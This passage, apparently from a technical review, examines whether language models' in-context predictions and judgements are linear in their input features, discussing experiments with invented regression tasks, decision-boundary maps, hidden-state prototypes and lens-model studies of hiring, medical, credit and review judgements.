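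GPT-3.5 may have based its answers on the labels of the demonstrations most similar to the query, as kernel regression and nearest-neighbour methods do. Its predictions would then level off or jump. On the diabetes task, the answers would stay within the range of the labels, which limits the absolute error. On a yes-or-no task, the probabilities would be pushed towards 0 and 1. Changing the label of one demonstration would help to identify this behaviour, because the change would affect only queries close to that demonstration, whereas under least squares it generally shifts predictions throughout the range.

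The queries were far outside the range of the demonstrations. The demonstrations were real patients, but each z-score in the queries was drawn uniformly from −5 to 5. With ten features, the typical patient is about 3.2 units from the average and the typical query about 9.1. In the synthetic task, about 5% of the demonstration labels are more than 4.9 from zero, compared with 53% of the correct answers to the queries. After 25 demonstrations with modest labels, a model may be less likely to give an answer three times as large as any of them.

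The mismatch is less obvious in a description-only prompt, which contains no patients to compare the query with. That could explain why demonstrations made the fit worse overall. It can't by itself explain the differences between the clinical tasks, because the queries in all of them were equally far outside the data, relative to the number of features. Drawing queries from the same range as the patients would show how much of the error comes from the extremes.

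### The breast cancer result

An ordinary least-squares fit should have left no error on the breast cancer task, because it had 31 coefficients and only 25 queries to fit. The low error with only a description therefore provides no information about GPT-3.5, and the large error with demonstrations is puzzling.

The fitting error could have come from numerical errors, a penalty on large weights, or a search that stopped before reaching the best fit. Under a penalty, larger logits tend to leave a larger error, so the error might have risen with the number of demonstrations only because GPT-3.5 had become more confident.

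Capstick and colleagues have released the code for their experiments, separately from their software package for eliciting priors, but it remains unclear which solver they used. It is also unclear whether each query had its own prompt, as the test requires, and how the analysis treated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite logits and could dominate the errors on all the yes-or-no tasks.

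Without the breast cancer task, hypothyroid is the only evidence that demonstrations make predictions on clinical tasks non-linear. That fit had 5 coefficients and 25 queries, so its error is meaningful, but it isn't directly comparable with the error for heart disease. If the answers were equally noisy on both tasks, the hypothyroid error would be about 1.4 times as large because a model with 5 coefficients fits less of the noise than one with 11. The difference between the histograms looks larger than that, but the comparison would be fairer on held-out queries.

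### Memorised datasets and newer models

Language models have often seen public datasets during training, which can make their predictions look better than they are. Capstick and colleagues applied two published memorisation tests to the public datasets. Such tests check, for example, whether a model can continue a dataset from its first few rows.

Memorisation is a smaller problem for the linearity test than for a test of accuracy. The queries were random numbers, so the model could not have copied the answers from memorised rows. Memorisation could still affect the results indirectly if the model recognised the dataset from the demonstrations and answered differently because of it. The urinary infection records had never been public, and the description-only error was low there as well, so a low error does not depend on having seen the data.

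The age of the model is a more serious limitation. Capstick and colleagues also elicited priors from GPT-4-turbo and from a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On heart disease, both produced considerably better priors than GPT-3.5. But a prior is a list of weights that the model outputs, and they did not fit linear models to either model's predictions. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on a newer model.

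Capstick and colleagues expected the approximation errors to shrink as language models improved, because they attributed the errors to inconsistent imitation of a linear model. A current model that can write out its working or run a short program should be able to compute 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ correctly. On a clinical task, it could follow the instruction by choosing ten weights and applying them to each query. The error would then be close to zero, regardless of how the model would have made its predictions without the instruction.

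## Pretrained language models on invented regression and classification tasks

GPT-3.5 struggled to apply a formula stated in its prompt. Several groups have used invented data to study how language models predict when they instead have to infer the rule from demonstrations. The experimenter picks a function, the prompt lists unnamed numbers with their outcomes, and the model predicts the outcome for a new row. The numbers have no meaning, so medical or other knowledge doesn't help, and the experimenter can compare every prediction with the correct answer. Unlike Capstick and colleagues, none of these groups fitted a linear model to the predictions, so the evidence on linearity has to come from the sizes of the errors and the shapes of the boundaries between classes.

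### Accurate predictions on linear data

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest. For the linear tasks, they drew the features from standard Gaussians and the weights uniformly between 0 and 100, and added no noise. They rounded the inputs to two decimals, and each prompt contained 50 demonstrations, one query and an instruction to reply with only a number. The table gives the average absolute error over 100 random datasets in which one of three features affected the label. Gradient boosting, one of the conventional methods compared, sums the predictions of many small decision trees.

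| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Linear regression should fit noiseless linear data exactly, and its error of 0.12 is about what rounding the inputs to two decimals would cause. The rounding moves an input by 0.0025 on average, and multiplying that by an average weight of 50 gives an error of 0.125. Claude 3 therefore came close to the best result that the rounded inputs allowed.

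Claude 3's predictions must also have been close to those of linear regression. Both errors are average distances from the same true values, so the two sets of predictions differ by at most 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 on average, while the labels have an average size of about 40. On this task, Claude 3's predictions were therefore nearly linear in the input features for queries like the demonstrations.

GPT-4 also beat several conventional methods, but its error doesn't support the same conclusion. Its error was about 2 on labels of about 40, and gradient boosting's was only slightly larger, even though gradient boosting predicts with a step function, which is flat except where it jumps.

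Even a perfect score on a linear task wouldn't show that a model uses a linear method. For example, a predictor for a single feature could join neighbouring demonstrations with straight segments. It would reproduce a line exactly between the outermost demonstrations if they all lay on that line, but it would follow a curve if they lay on one.

Adding noise to the labels would distinguish this predictor from OLS. With 50 demonstrations and noise of variance σ², the OLS line has an expected squared error of about 0.04σ² relative to the true line, because it averages out the noise. The joined segments pass through every noisy point, so their expected squared error is about 0.67σ². The linear tasks of Vacareanu and colleagues had no noise, so results on them can't distinguish the two predictors.

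### The same models on curved data

Vacareanu and colleagues also used non-linear functions. Some were standard benchmarks, and others were new, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. One of the new functions was a line with waves:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), with x between 0 and 100

Claude 3 Opus had the lowest error of all the methods on this function, and eight of the ten most accurate methods were language models. The language models beat the conventional methods by a wide margin, so their predictions must have followed the function's waves to some extent.

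A linearity test could easily miss this nonlinearity. The waves are uncorrelated with x over this range, so the best-fitting line has a slope of exactly 1. If a model reproduced the function perfectly, that line would explain 95% of the variance in its predictions (an R² of 0.95), even though it would typically be off by 6.4.

In Friedman #2, a standard benchmark, the label is close to the product of two features. A linear function captures about 87% of the variance of that product, and the interaction between the two features accounts for the rest. Only a linear regression with added squares and products did better than Claude 3. Plain linear regression did worse than Claude 3, which suggests that Claude 3's predictions included the interaction.

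When randomly initialised neural networks generated the labels, language models generally beat simple rules such as repeating the average label, but they still did poorly. So they can't fit every function from 50 examples.

Garg and colleagues had to train separate small transformers to get linear and non-linear predictors. With the same weights, Claude 3 was nearly linear after linear demonstrations and non-linear after curved ones. An ideal predictor whose prior includes both kinds of function would also behave this way, but so would the joined segments. Whether a model's predictions are linear therefore depends on the demonstrations, and a test result applies only to prompts like the ones tested.

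### Functions of known smoothness

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, compared language models with references whose errors are known. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, so the correct Gaussian-process regression gives the best possible predictions on average. They used two kernels, the squared exponential, which produces very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½, which produces jagged ones, each with length scales of 1 and 8. A longer length scale makes the function change more slowly.

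The main models were Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Each prompt contained up to 49 demonstrations and an instruction to reply with only an estimate. The demonstrations had one to four features, each with a value between 0 and 29.

The errors fell with more demonstrations and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression. They were well below the expected error of one-nearest-neighbour. The two larger models did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. Other families varied widely. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, beat one-nearest-neighbour only occasionally, and the Mistral models did very badly.

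Beating one-nearest-neighbour is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the variation in the labels is noise. Akata and colleagues state a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. The table shows the expected absolute errors under these settings.

| Predictor | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|
| Knows the function exactly | 0.025 |
| Always answers zero | 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour, with a demonstration at the query itself | 0.036 |
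| Nearest neighbour, with every demonstration far away | 0.050 |

(The paper's final formula for the nearest-neighbour error omits a square root that its derivation contains. These figures include it.)

Copying the nearest label also copies its noise, so on average it never beats a constant answer of zero. A model could therefore stay below the nearest-neighbour error by ignoring the query, and its predictions would then be perfectly linear, with weights of zero. The models also approach the Gaussian-process reference, which is better evidence that they learned something about the functions.

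With one feature, a model would have to make non-linear predictions to fit the functions fully. For the smooth kernel with a length scale of 8, the best straight line accounts for about a quarter of a function's variance over inputs from 0 to 29. That figure uses the kernel as Akata and colleagues print it. With the length scale squared in the formula, as is usual, the share is about 60%. For the jagged kernel, the best line accounts for about a third at most.

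On functions with short length scales, the language models had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression after a few demonstrations. No method can beat the correct Gaussian process on average, so either the Gaussian process used here was imperfect, perhaps because it estimated its settings from very few points, or the difference was due to chance.

### Rough functions or smooth ones

Akata and colleagues then asked what kind of function the models seemed to be biased toward. For each prediction, they computed the distribution that a Gaussian process with a candidate kernel would give for the answer, and recorded the log-likelihood of the model's answer under that distribution. They took the kernel with the highest average log-likelihood as the best description of the model's bias.

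With one feature, the jagged Matérn ½ kernel scored highest and the squared exponential lowest, even when the functions in the prompt were smooth. With two features, a kernel of intermediate smoothness scored highest, and with three or four, the squared exponential did.

Akata and colleagues point out that the method is biased towards rough kernels. A rough kernel predicts a wider distribution for values between two demonstrations, which penalises a miss less. To check how much this matters, they replaced the language models with Gaussian processes whose kernels they knew. The analysis failed to recover those kernels. Predictions from a squared-exponential process on smooth functions scored much higher under Matérn ½ than under the true kernel.

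The correction adds the same extra variance, τ², to every kernel's distribution, using the τ² that makes the predictions most likely overall. Suppose, for example, that a model's answer is 0.15 away from the mean prediction of both kernels, and that the standard deviation is 0.05 under the smooth kernel and 0.2 under the rough one. The table shows the log-likelihoods without the correction and with τ = 0.15.

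| | Smooth kernel | Rough kernel |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.4 | 0.4 |
| τ = 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The answer is equally far from both means, but the uncorrected score strongly favours the rough kernel. The corrected score narrowly favours the smooth kernel.

On the real data, the correction moved the results towards smoother kernels in some cases. But within the squared-exponential family, short length scales still scored higher than long ones, so Akata and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards less predictable functions.

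A few wild answers may explain part of this preference. For the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, the average log-likelihood before correction was about −6,390 under the squared exponential with a length scale of 8. The log-likelihood falls with the square of the miss, and the predicted variance can't be smaller than the noise variance of 0.001, so an average this low requires a root-mean-square miss of at least 3.6. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Misses that large have little to do with whether the model expects smooth functions, but a kernel with a short length scale gives them a higher likelihood because its distributions are wider.

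None of the candidate kernels was linear, so we can't tell from the analysis whether a linear one would have explained the predictions better. Adding the dot-product kernel, which turns a Gaussian process into Bayesian linear regression, would have been a simple way to find out.

Further training can change the shape of the predictions. Akata and colleagues trained small matrices added to the 8-billion-parameter network on smooth functions, either by showing it the correct answers or by rewarding small errors. Both methods lowered its errors on new functions and made its predictions for smooth functions more likely under smooth kernels. Training with rewards worked better than training on correct answers when the test functions were jagged.

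### Fragmented boundaries between classes

In classification, a map of the predicted labels gives a quick check of linearity. If the logit is a weighted sum of two features, the points where it equals zero form a straight line, with one label on each side. A straight path can cross this line only once, so three points along the path with labels A, B and A, in that order, rule out a linear logit. A straight boundary doesn't prove that the logit is linear, since tanh of a weighted sum has the same boundary as the sum itself.

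Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew such maps in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt listed 128 pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", then asked for the label of a new pair. They repeated this query for each of the 2,500 points on a 50 by 50 grid to make one map. They tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

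The maps were fragmented, even for GPT-4o and even when a straight line separated the two classes in the data. Larger models tended to be more accurate on test points but didn't have smoother boundaries. Llama-2-7B's map stayed fragmented when the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 256, although accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations.

These maps are direct evidence against linear logits, but they don't show how large the departure from linearity was. The logit is near zero close to the boundary, so a small ripple there is enough to flip the label. Suppose the logit is x plus a ripple of ±0.3, and x runs from −5 to 5. The labels can alternate several times between −0.3 and 0.3, while a line still accounts for more than 98% of the logit's variance. An isolated patch of the wrong label at x = 3 would require a deviation of at least 3. Fitting a linear model to the logits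 of the open models would have measured the size of the departure.

Random answers can't explain the fragments in the open models' maps, because Zhao and colleagues read the two labels' scores directly from the network and took the higher one. For GPT-4o they had to use the label the model generated, so random choices near the boundary may have contributed to the fragments.

The maps also depended on details that would not affect logistic regression. Shuffling the same 32 demonstrations or renaming the classes changed the map of Llama-3-8B. Storing the weights of Llama-2-7B with 4 bits instead of 8 flipped the label in regions where its predictions had been highly uncertain. A linear fit to one such prompt would describe that ordering and those class names, and might not carry over to another prompt.

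Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, smoothed the decision boundaries only when it used tasks other than the one in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned on the prompt's own 128 demonstrations, and the boundaries stayed rough. They became smoother on new tasks after fine-tuning on 1,000 invented classification tasks with boundaries shaped like lines, circles or moons. Training on linear tasks alone also smoothed the boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes, so the model had learned more than how to draw straight lines. It may have learned to treat nearby numbers alike, which helps with any simple boundary. Consistent with this explanation, retraining the layers that take in the numbers worked better than retraining the last layer, which produces the answer.

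Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, drew similar maps for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it 60 labelled points in each of 20 two-dimensional tasks and asked it to label a 20 by 20 grid. The model's labels matched those of a Gaussian-process classifier on 91.6% of the grid and those of one-nearest-neighbour on 91.0%. Most disagreements were near the boundaries.

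These figures suggest that the model relies on nearby demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Garnelo and Czarnecki fitted the textbook methods to the data, not to the model's answers. Two classifiers that each label 95% of the points correctly in a two-class task must agree on at least 90% of them, however differently they work. Only a few of the 20 tasks have a straight boundary, so a linear method would rank low in this comparison even if Claude drew straight boundaries whenever they fitted. The procedure can also hide fragments, because the model labelled 100 points per request, so its earlier answers could influence later ones, and because the final map shows the most common label over ten runs.

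### Class averages in the hidden states

Research on hidden states, the vectors that a network computes internally, points to a much simpler rule. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used sentences with invented labels instead of numerical features. They computed a hidden state for each sentence, chose a direction in the space of hidden states, and labelled each sentence by whether its hidden state's projection onto that direction was positive or negative. The correct rule was therefore linear in the hidden states.

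Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters learned these labels well when the sentences differed a lot along the direction. When the sentences hardly differed along it, the models learned little, even from hundreds of demonstrations.

Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple rules that work on the hidden states. A prototype rule, which keeps only the average of each class and picks the class with the nearer average, predicted the models' answers better than rules that store every demonstration or adjust a linear boundary after each one. Even so, its predictions were apparently right no more than about 70% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of the adjustable linear rules did better than the language models at the task itself, so the models did not make full use of the information in their hidden states.

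With two classes, the prototype rule is itself linear if it uses ordinary straight-line distance. Call the hidden state of the query h and the two class averages a and b. The rule picks the first class when

‖h − a‖² < ‖h − b‖²

Expanding both sides gives ‖h‖² − 2h·a + ‖a‖² < ‖h‖² − 2h·b + ‖b‖². The term ‖h‖² cancels, which leaves

h·(a − b) > (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of h and the right-hand side is a constant, so the boundary is a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, halfway between the two averages. Comparing the angles between h and the averages also gives a flat boundary, but summing the absolute differences between their entries generally does not.

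A boundary that is straight in the space of hidden states can still look fragmented on a map of the original features. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network represents a number from 0 to 99 by its two digits, so that 39 becomes (3, 9) and 40 becomes (4, 0). These numbers are neighbours, but their representations are far apart. Let the demonstrations of class A be 12, 25 and 38, and those of class B be 61, 73 and 87. The averages of the digits are (2, 5) for A and (7, 3.67) for B, and the prototype rule gives these labels:

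| Query | 0–39 | 40–42 | 43–49 | 50–56 | 57–59 | 60–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B |

The rule is exactly linear in the digits, but the label changes five times as the number increases. A single cut-off at 50 would have separated the demonstrations perfectly.

The findings of Zhao and colleagues and of Xiong and colleagues are compatible, because a language model could compare a query with class averages in its hidden states and still produce fragmented maps if those states don't change smoothly with the numbers in the prompt. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' account of in-context learning as kernel regression, predictions that are linear in a representation need not be linear in an input feature such as a patient's blood pressure. Xiong and colleagues didn't test numerical features, so this explanation of the fragmented maps is only a possibility. One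 could check it by applying the prototype rule to the hidden states of Zhao and colleagues' grid points and seeing whether the same fragments appear.

### Written reasoning and code

In most of these experiments, the model had to answer immediately. Current models can write out intermediate steps or run a program, and could in principle use either method to perform an explicit linear regression. There is no known test of whether a frontier model's predictions are linear when it works this way, so the evidence is indirect.

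Two theoretical papers describe how written steps could help. A transformer of limited depth can perform only a limited number of gradient descent steps before it answers, but if it writes down its current estimate of the regression weights, it can read the estimate back and improve it again. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a model that learns such an update and applies it repeatedly to a new regression task. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), a model is trained on the successive weights from gradient descent and reproduces the procedure on new tasks. Both papers study simplified models built for regression, not language models trained on text.

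A model that wrote down weights and applied them correctly would be linear as long as the weights stayed the same. But a linearity test sends each query in a separate request, and the model would work out its weights afresh each time. Suppose there are ten features and each weight varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction would vary by about 0.3 for a query 3.2 units from the average, the length of a typical patient's row, and by about 0.9 for a query 9.1 units away, which is typical of the range from −5 to 5. With only one answer per query, this variation could look like curvature. Repeating queries at several distances would show that the variation grows with distance.

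The available results with written reasoning are not encouraging. Garnelo and Czarnecki told Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the data before answering and allowed up to 16,000 tokens of output, but no tools. On a set of classification tasks with more features, its accuracy fell as they added features, while the accuracy of eight conventional methods held steady or rose. One of these tasks had noiseless classes that a linear boundary separates perfectly, with 150 points and up to 32 features, and the model failed on it too as the number of features grew. (Garnelo's employer builds specialised models for tables, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.)

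The model could read the numbers. When Garnelo and Czarnecki included the correct label as one of up to 60 columns, the model found and copied that column almost without error. Copying a column is a linear rule with a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, so the model's difficulty was in combining many features.

The amount of arithmetic may be part of the reason. With 120 demonstrations and 32 features, setting up the least-squares equations takes more than 60,000 multiplications, which would not fit into 16,000 tokens. With 60 demonstrations and two features, it takes a few hundred. Garnelo and Czarnecki leave the cause open. They compared the answers on the larger tasks with those of 252 versions of textbook classifiers, including many linear ones, and the closest classifier matched only 64.8% of the answers.

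In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 20 real datasets with tools switched off. Letting the models reason in writing, with a smaller budget of 2,000 tokens for most of them, did not substantially improve accuracy. They measured errors against the true outcomes and didn't examine whether the predictions were linear.

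A model's description of its own rule can't replace testing its predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for its rule along with its predictions on the 20 two-dimensional tasks. The stated rule did not match the data in 14 of them, though in four of those the predictions were still largely right. Vacareanu and colleagues also found explanations that did not fit the predicted values. A model might therefore state a weighted sum that its predictions don't follow.

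Letting the model run code would remove the arithmetic problem. A short program can compute the OLS weights for hundreds of demonstrations and apply them to any query with almost no approximation error. But the model might not write a program that uses OLS. The program could just as well fit a random forest, or try several methods and keep the one that best predicts held-out demonstrations, and the method might change from one request to the next. Saving the program with each answer would show which method it used. If the program fits a weighted sum, its output is linear in the features, and the queries are needed only to check that the model reports that output unchanged.

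## Linear models fitted to language models' judgements without demonstrations

A language model that scores a job applicant or looks for fake reviews often gets a task description and the case to judge, but no demonstrations. Psychologists have long studied human experts in a similar position. They could record the cases and the judgements but not the experts' thinking, so they fitted linear models to the judgements.

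### Linear models of human judges

The tradition goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared judgement to seeing the world through a lens made of cues. A doctor can't observe a disease directly, only imperfect signs of it such as a temperature, a cough and some test results. Brunswik's followers regressed doctors' judgements on such cues, much as the linearity test regresses a language model's predictions on the features. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who noted that linear models tend to fit human judgements quite well. Terms for curves and interactions usually explain only a small part of the variance.

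In 1960 Paul Hoffman warned that a formula fitted to a judge's answers can reproduce them without resembling the judge's reasoning. He called the fitted models "paramorphic", after minerals that share a chemical composition but differ in crystal structure. For example, suppose a judge chooses between two drugs rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The judge picks the safer drug and looks at the second attribute only if the drugs tie on safety, at the third only if they also tie on the second, and so on. This judge never weighs one attribute against another, but if the ratings count as −1, 0 and 1, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 predicts every choice. A one-step difference in safety changes the sum by 27, and the other three attributes together can offset at most 26.

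The weights can be uncertain too. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that weighted sums often predict outcomes well even if all the weights are equal in size, provided each has the right sign. Quite different weights can therefore give similar predictions. A 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth covered lens model studies of 249 task environments. According to the summary in *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), it found that people systematically give cues weights that don't match how well the cues predict outcomes.

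### The lens model equation

The lens model uses two regressions on the same cues, one for the true outcomes and one for the judgements. The lens model equation combines them:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, the achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the linear model fitted to it, so it measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome.
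- R_s is the correlation between the judgements and the linear model fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the two linear models' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the outcome requires.
- C is the correlation between what the two linear models miss, that is, between their residuals.

The equation follows from splitting the truth and the judgements each into a linear part and a residual. Least squares makes each residual uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues, so the covariance of truth and judgement is the covariance of the linear parts plus the covariance of the residuals. Dividing by the standard deviations of truth and judgement gives the equation.

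Suppose a doctor's forecasts have R_e = 0.6, R_s = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0.25. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 and the second is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the achievement is 0.552. The R² of the linearity test is R_s² = 0.64, which leaves 36% of the variation in the forecasts unexplained. If C were zero, that 36% would not help predict the disease, and the doctor's achievement would fall to 0.432. Replacing the doctor with the linear model of the doctor would then improve the forecasts, because the model would correlate with the truth at G × R_e = 0.54.

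Only R_s measures linearity. A positive C may mean that the doctor has correctly recognised a curve or interaction, but it may also come from a cue missing from the regressions, such as how ill the patient looks. C can be zero even when the forecasts are strongly non-linear, if the non-linear part is unrelated to the outcome.

### Six studies of language models

Several groups have recently fitted linear models to language models' judgements. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues had a model score invented freelancers for software projects (*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, 2026). Han, Kim and colleagues analysed estimates of heart-disease risk and kidney function (*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, 2026). Weller and Barkett studied rulings on the right to a fair trial and decisions on consumer credit. Laubrock asked models to recognise machine-written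 chat messages and fake hotel reviews (*Represented but misread*, 2026). Freedman and Toni studied choices between drugs, policies or software (*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, 2026), and Cao, Liu and colleagues studied choices between two chatbot answers (*JudgeProfile*, 2026).

| Judgement | Models | Cues | Cases | Linear fit | Non-linear rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring score | 1 | 12 or so profile attributes | 172,800 | R² 0.90 | Little gain |
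| Heart-disease risk | 3 | 20 | 20,000 | – | None |
| Court ruling | 10 | 45 | 1,000 | – | None |
| Credit decision | 5 | 20 | 600 | AUC 0.91–0.94, cross-validated | None |
| Machine-written message | 6 families | 34 | 300 | – | None |
| Fake review | 4 families | 15 | 1,600 | – | None |
| Choice between options | 4 families, 2 settings each | 4 | 500 per theme | 80% of held-out choices | Two other models, similar results |
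| Better chatbot answer | 21 | 87 | 50,013 | About 82% of verdicts | None |

A dash marks a study whose results focus on the weights rather than on how closely they fit.

### Numerical scores

The hiring study gives the clearest evidence of nearly linear judgements. Hoffmann and colleagues paired 10,800 profiles with 16 project briefs, covering every combination of the chosen attributes, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each pair a score out of 10. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, and the linear model's predictions were typically off by about 0.4 points.

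Little of that error came from random variation in the scores, because the three scores for each pair differed in only 2.5% of pairs. Rounding to whole points would account for about half of the squared error. Interactions between features probably account for some of the rest, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that signs of competence had different weights for different demographic groups.

A weighted sum can also reach an R² of 0.90 when the attributes interact. If a recruiter rated skills and experience from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings, a weighted sum of the ratings would still reach an R² of 0.92 over all nine combinations. The hiring regression also gives each of the five daily rates, from €300 to €500, its own coefficient. The fit therefore shows that the attributes' effects nearly add up, but it doesn't show that the effect of the daily rate is linear.

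In the medical study, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the ten-year risk of 20,000 simulated patients, ten times per patient. The linear model fitted to GPT-4's answers ranked 357,113 real people by risk slightly better than a standard medical equation did. Its concordance, the share of comparable pairs put in the right order, was 0.736, against 0.726 for the equation. This comparison measures error against the true outcomes and provides little evidence about approximation error.

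For kidney function, Han, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear model to the logarithm of the language models' estimates, with a change of slope at a set creatinine level. They chose this form over a weighted sum of the raw features because the standard equation multiplies powers of the blood's creatinine level by factors for age and sex. If the language models follow that equation, their estimates do not change linearly with creatinine. Their direct estimates also clustered around particular values, while the fitted ones varied smoothly. This suggests rounding, which a smooth formula would not reproduce.

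*LAMP* (2025) fits local linear models, each of which describes a language model's probabilities only near one case. A good fit over such a narrow range of queries is weaker evidence of linearity than a good fit over a wider range.

### Decisions, choices and verdicts

For credit decisions, Weller and Barkett measured the fit by the AUC, the probability that the linear model gives a randomly chosen approved applicant a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the five language models' decisions and 0.776 for the bank's own past decisions, so a linear model predicted the language models' decisions much better than the bank's. The figure for DeepSeek-v3.2 is less certain than the others because that model approved only 33 of the 600 applicants (5.5%).

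A high AUC, like a straight boundary between classes, doesn't show that the logit itself is linear. Weller and Barkett fitted only linear models, which they acknowledge can't express interactions.

Freedman and Toni used the same kind of choice as in the drug example above, with four attributes rated low, medium or high. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B with and without extended reasoning. For each theme and setting, they fitted a logistic model to 4,800 answers to 400 problems and tested it on 100 new problems. The logistic models correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices overall, ranging from 65% to 89%. Giving all four attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate, so the fitted weights mattered more here than Dawes's results might suggest.

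Much of the remaining fifth of the choices reflects inconsistency rather than non-linearity. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem with the options and attributes in a different order, two answers agreed only 73% of the time. At that rate, any rule that gives one answer per problem can match at most about 84% of the choices. (A preference for the option listed first would raise this limit somewhat, because the linear model's intercept can capture it.) The linear model was already close to this limit. Even so, the fit can't distinguish a language model that weighs the attributes from one that goes through them in order of importance.

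In *JudgeProfile*, the cues are themselves judgements. Cao and colleagues asked each of 21 language models which of two answers was better overall and, separately, which rated higher on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and accuracy. They then fitted a logistic model to predict a language model's overall verdict from its own attribute judgements. Its accuracy was about 82% on average, and between 77% and 85% for the four language models with results on held-out pairs. The fit is linear in a representation of the answers, as in the kernel-regression account of language models, but not necessarily in the features of the text. Cao and colleagues leave interactions between attributes, and weights that change with the question, to future work.

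### Linear but wrong

Laubrock is the only one of the six to use the full lens model equation. Laubrock tested open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and measured each judgement as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the options. Reading the probabilities directly avoids random answers and the infinite logits that rounding can produce.

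The results show why cross-validation matters. With 34 cues and 300 chat messages, R_e fell from 0.56 on the messages used for fitting to 0.40 in cross-validation. With 15 cues and 1,600 reviews, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55.

For the chat messages, G was negative in most of the models further trained to act as assistants. In Gemma 3 12B, its cross-validated value was −0.58. The model tended to attribute messages with longer words and more adjectives to machines, but the students used more of both. The first term of the equation is then −0.58 × 0.40 × R_s, or about −0.23 R_s. This term lowers achievement more when the answers follow their linear model more closely, so a model can be highly linear and do worse than chance.

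### A linear observer and a Bayesian one

A further study compares linear models with Bayesian ones, which may sound like a test of linearity. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, from text, an image or both. They fitted several formulas to the answers. The linear observer answers wx + b, where x is the true value. The static Bayesian observer averages x with a prior guess m, weighting each by its precision (the inverse of its variance):

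answer = (τₓx + τₚm)/(τₓ + τₚ)

This is also a straight line in x. If x has a precision of 3 and the prior guess of 0.5 has a precision of 1, the line is 0.75x + 0.125, and no set of answers can distinguish it from a linear observer with the same slope and intercept.

After every trial, the sequential Bayesian observer moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards x, where K doesn't depend on x. With the earlier trials held fixed, its answer is K x plus a constant, so it is also a linear predictor. Evidence for Bayesian behaviour in this study is therefore not evidence against linearity. The non-linear alternatives are the versions that take logarithms of the stimulus and the answer.

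The study's best evidence of non-linearity comes from combining text and images. Ma, Wang and Fountas tried to predict each model's answer to both inputs together from its answers to the text alone and the image alone. For Llama-4 Maverick, a random forest fitted better than a weighted average, and the model was more accurate than the best linear combination of its separate answers. They infer that it combines the two inputs non-linearly. But a model given both inputs may use information that neither separate answer reflects, in which case no function of those answers, linear or not, would describe what it does. The inference also requires the random forest to fit better on held-out answers.

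### Comparison with GPT-3.5's clinical predictions

None of the six studies reports including demonstrations in the prompts used for its linear fits, so the fits apply only to the description-only case. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2, 8 or 16 labelled examples and the judgements improved, but the published lens analysis compares models at different stages of training, not prompts with different numbers of examples. The prompts in the study by Ma, Wang and Fountas included earlier trials, but with the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. Those trials can show the usual range of the quantity but not how it relates to the stimulus.

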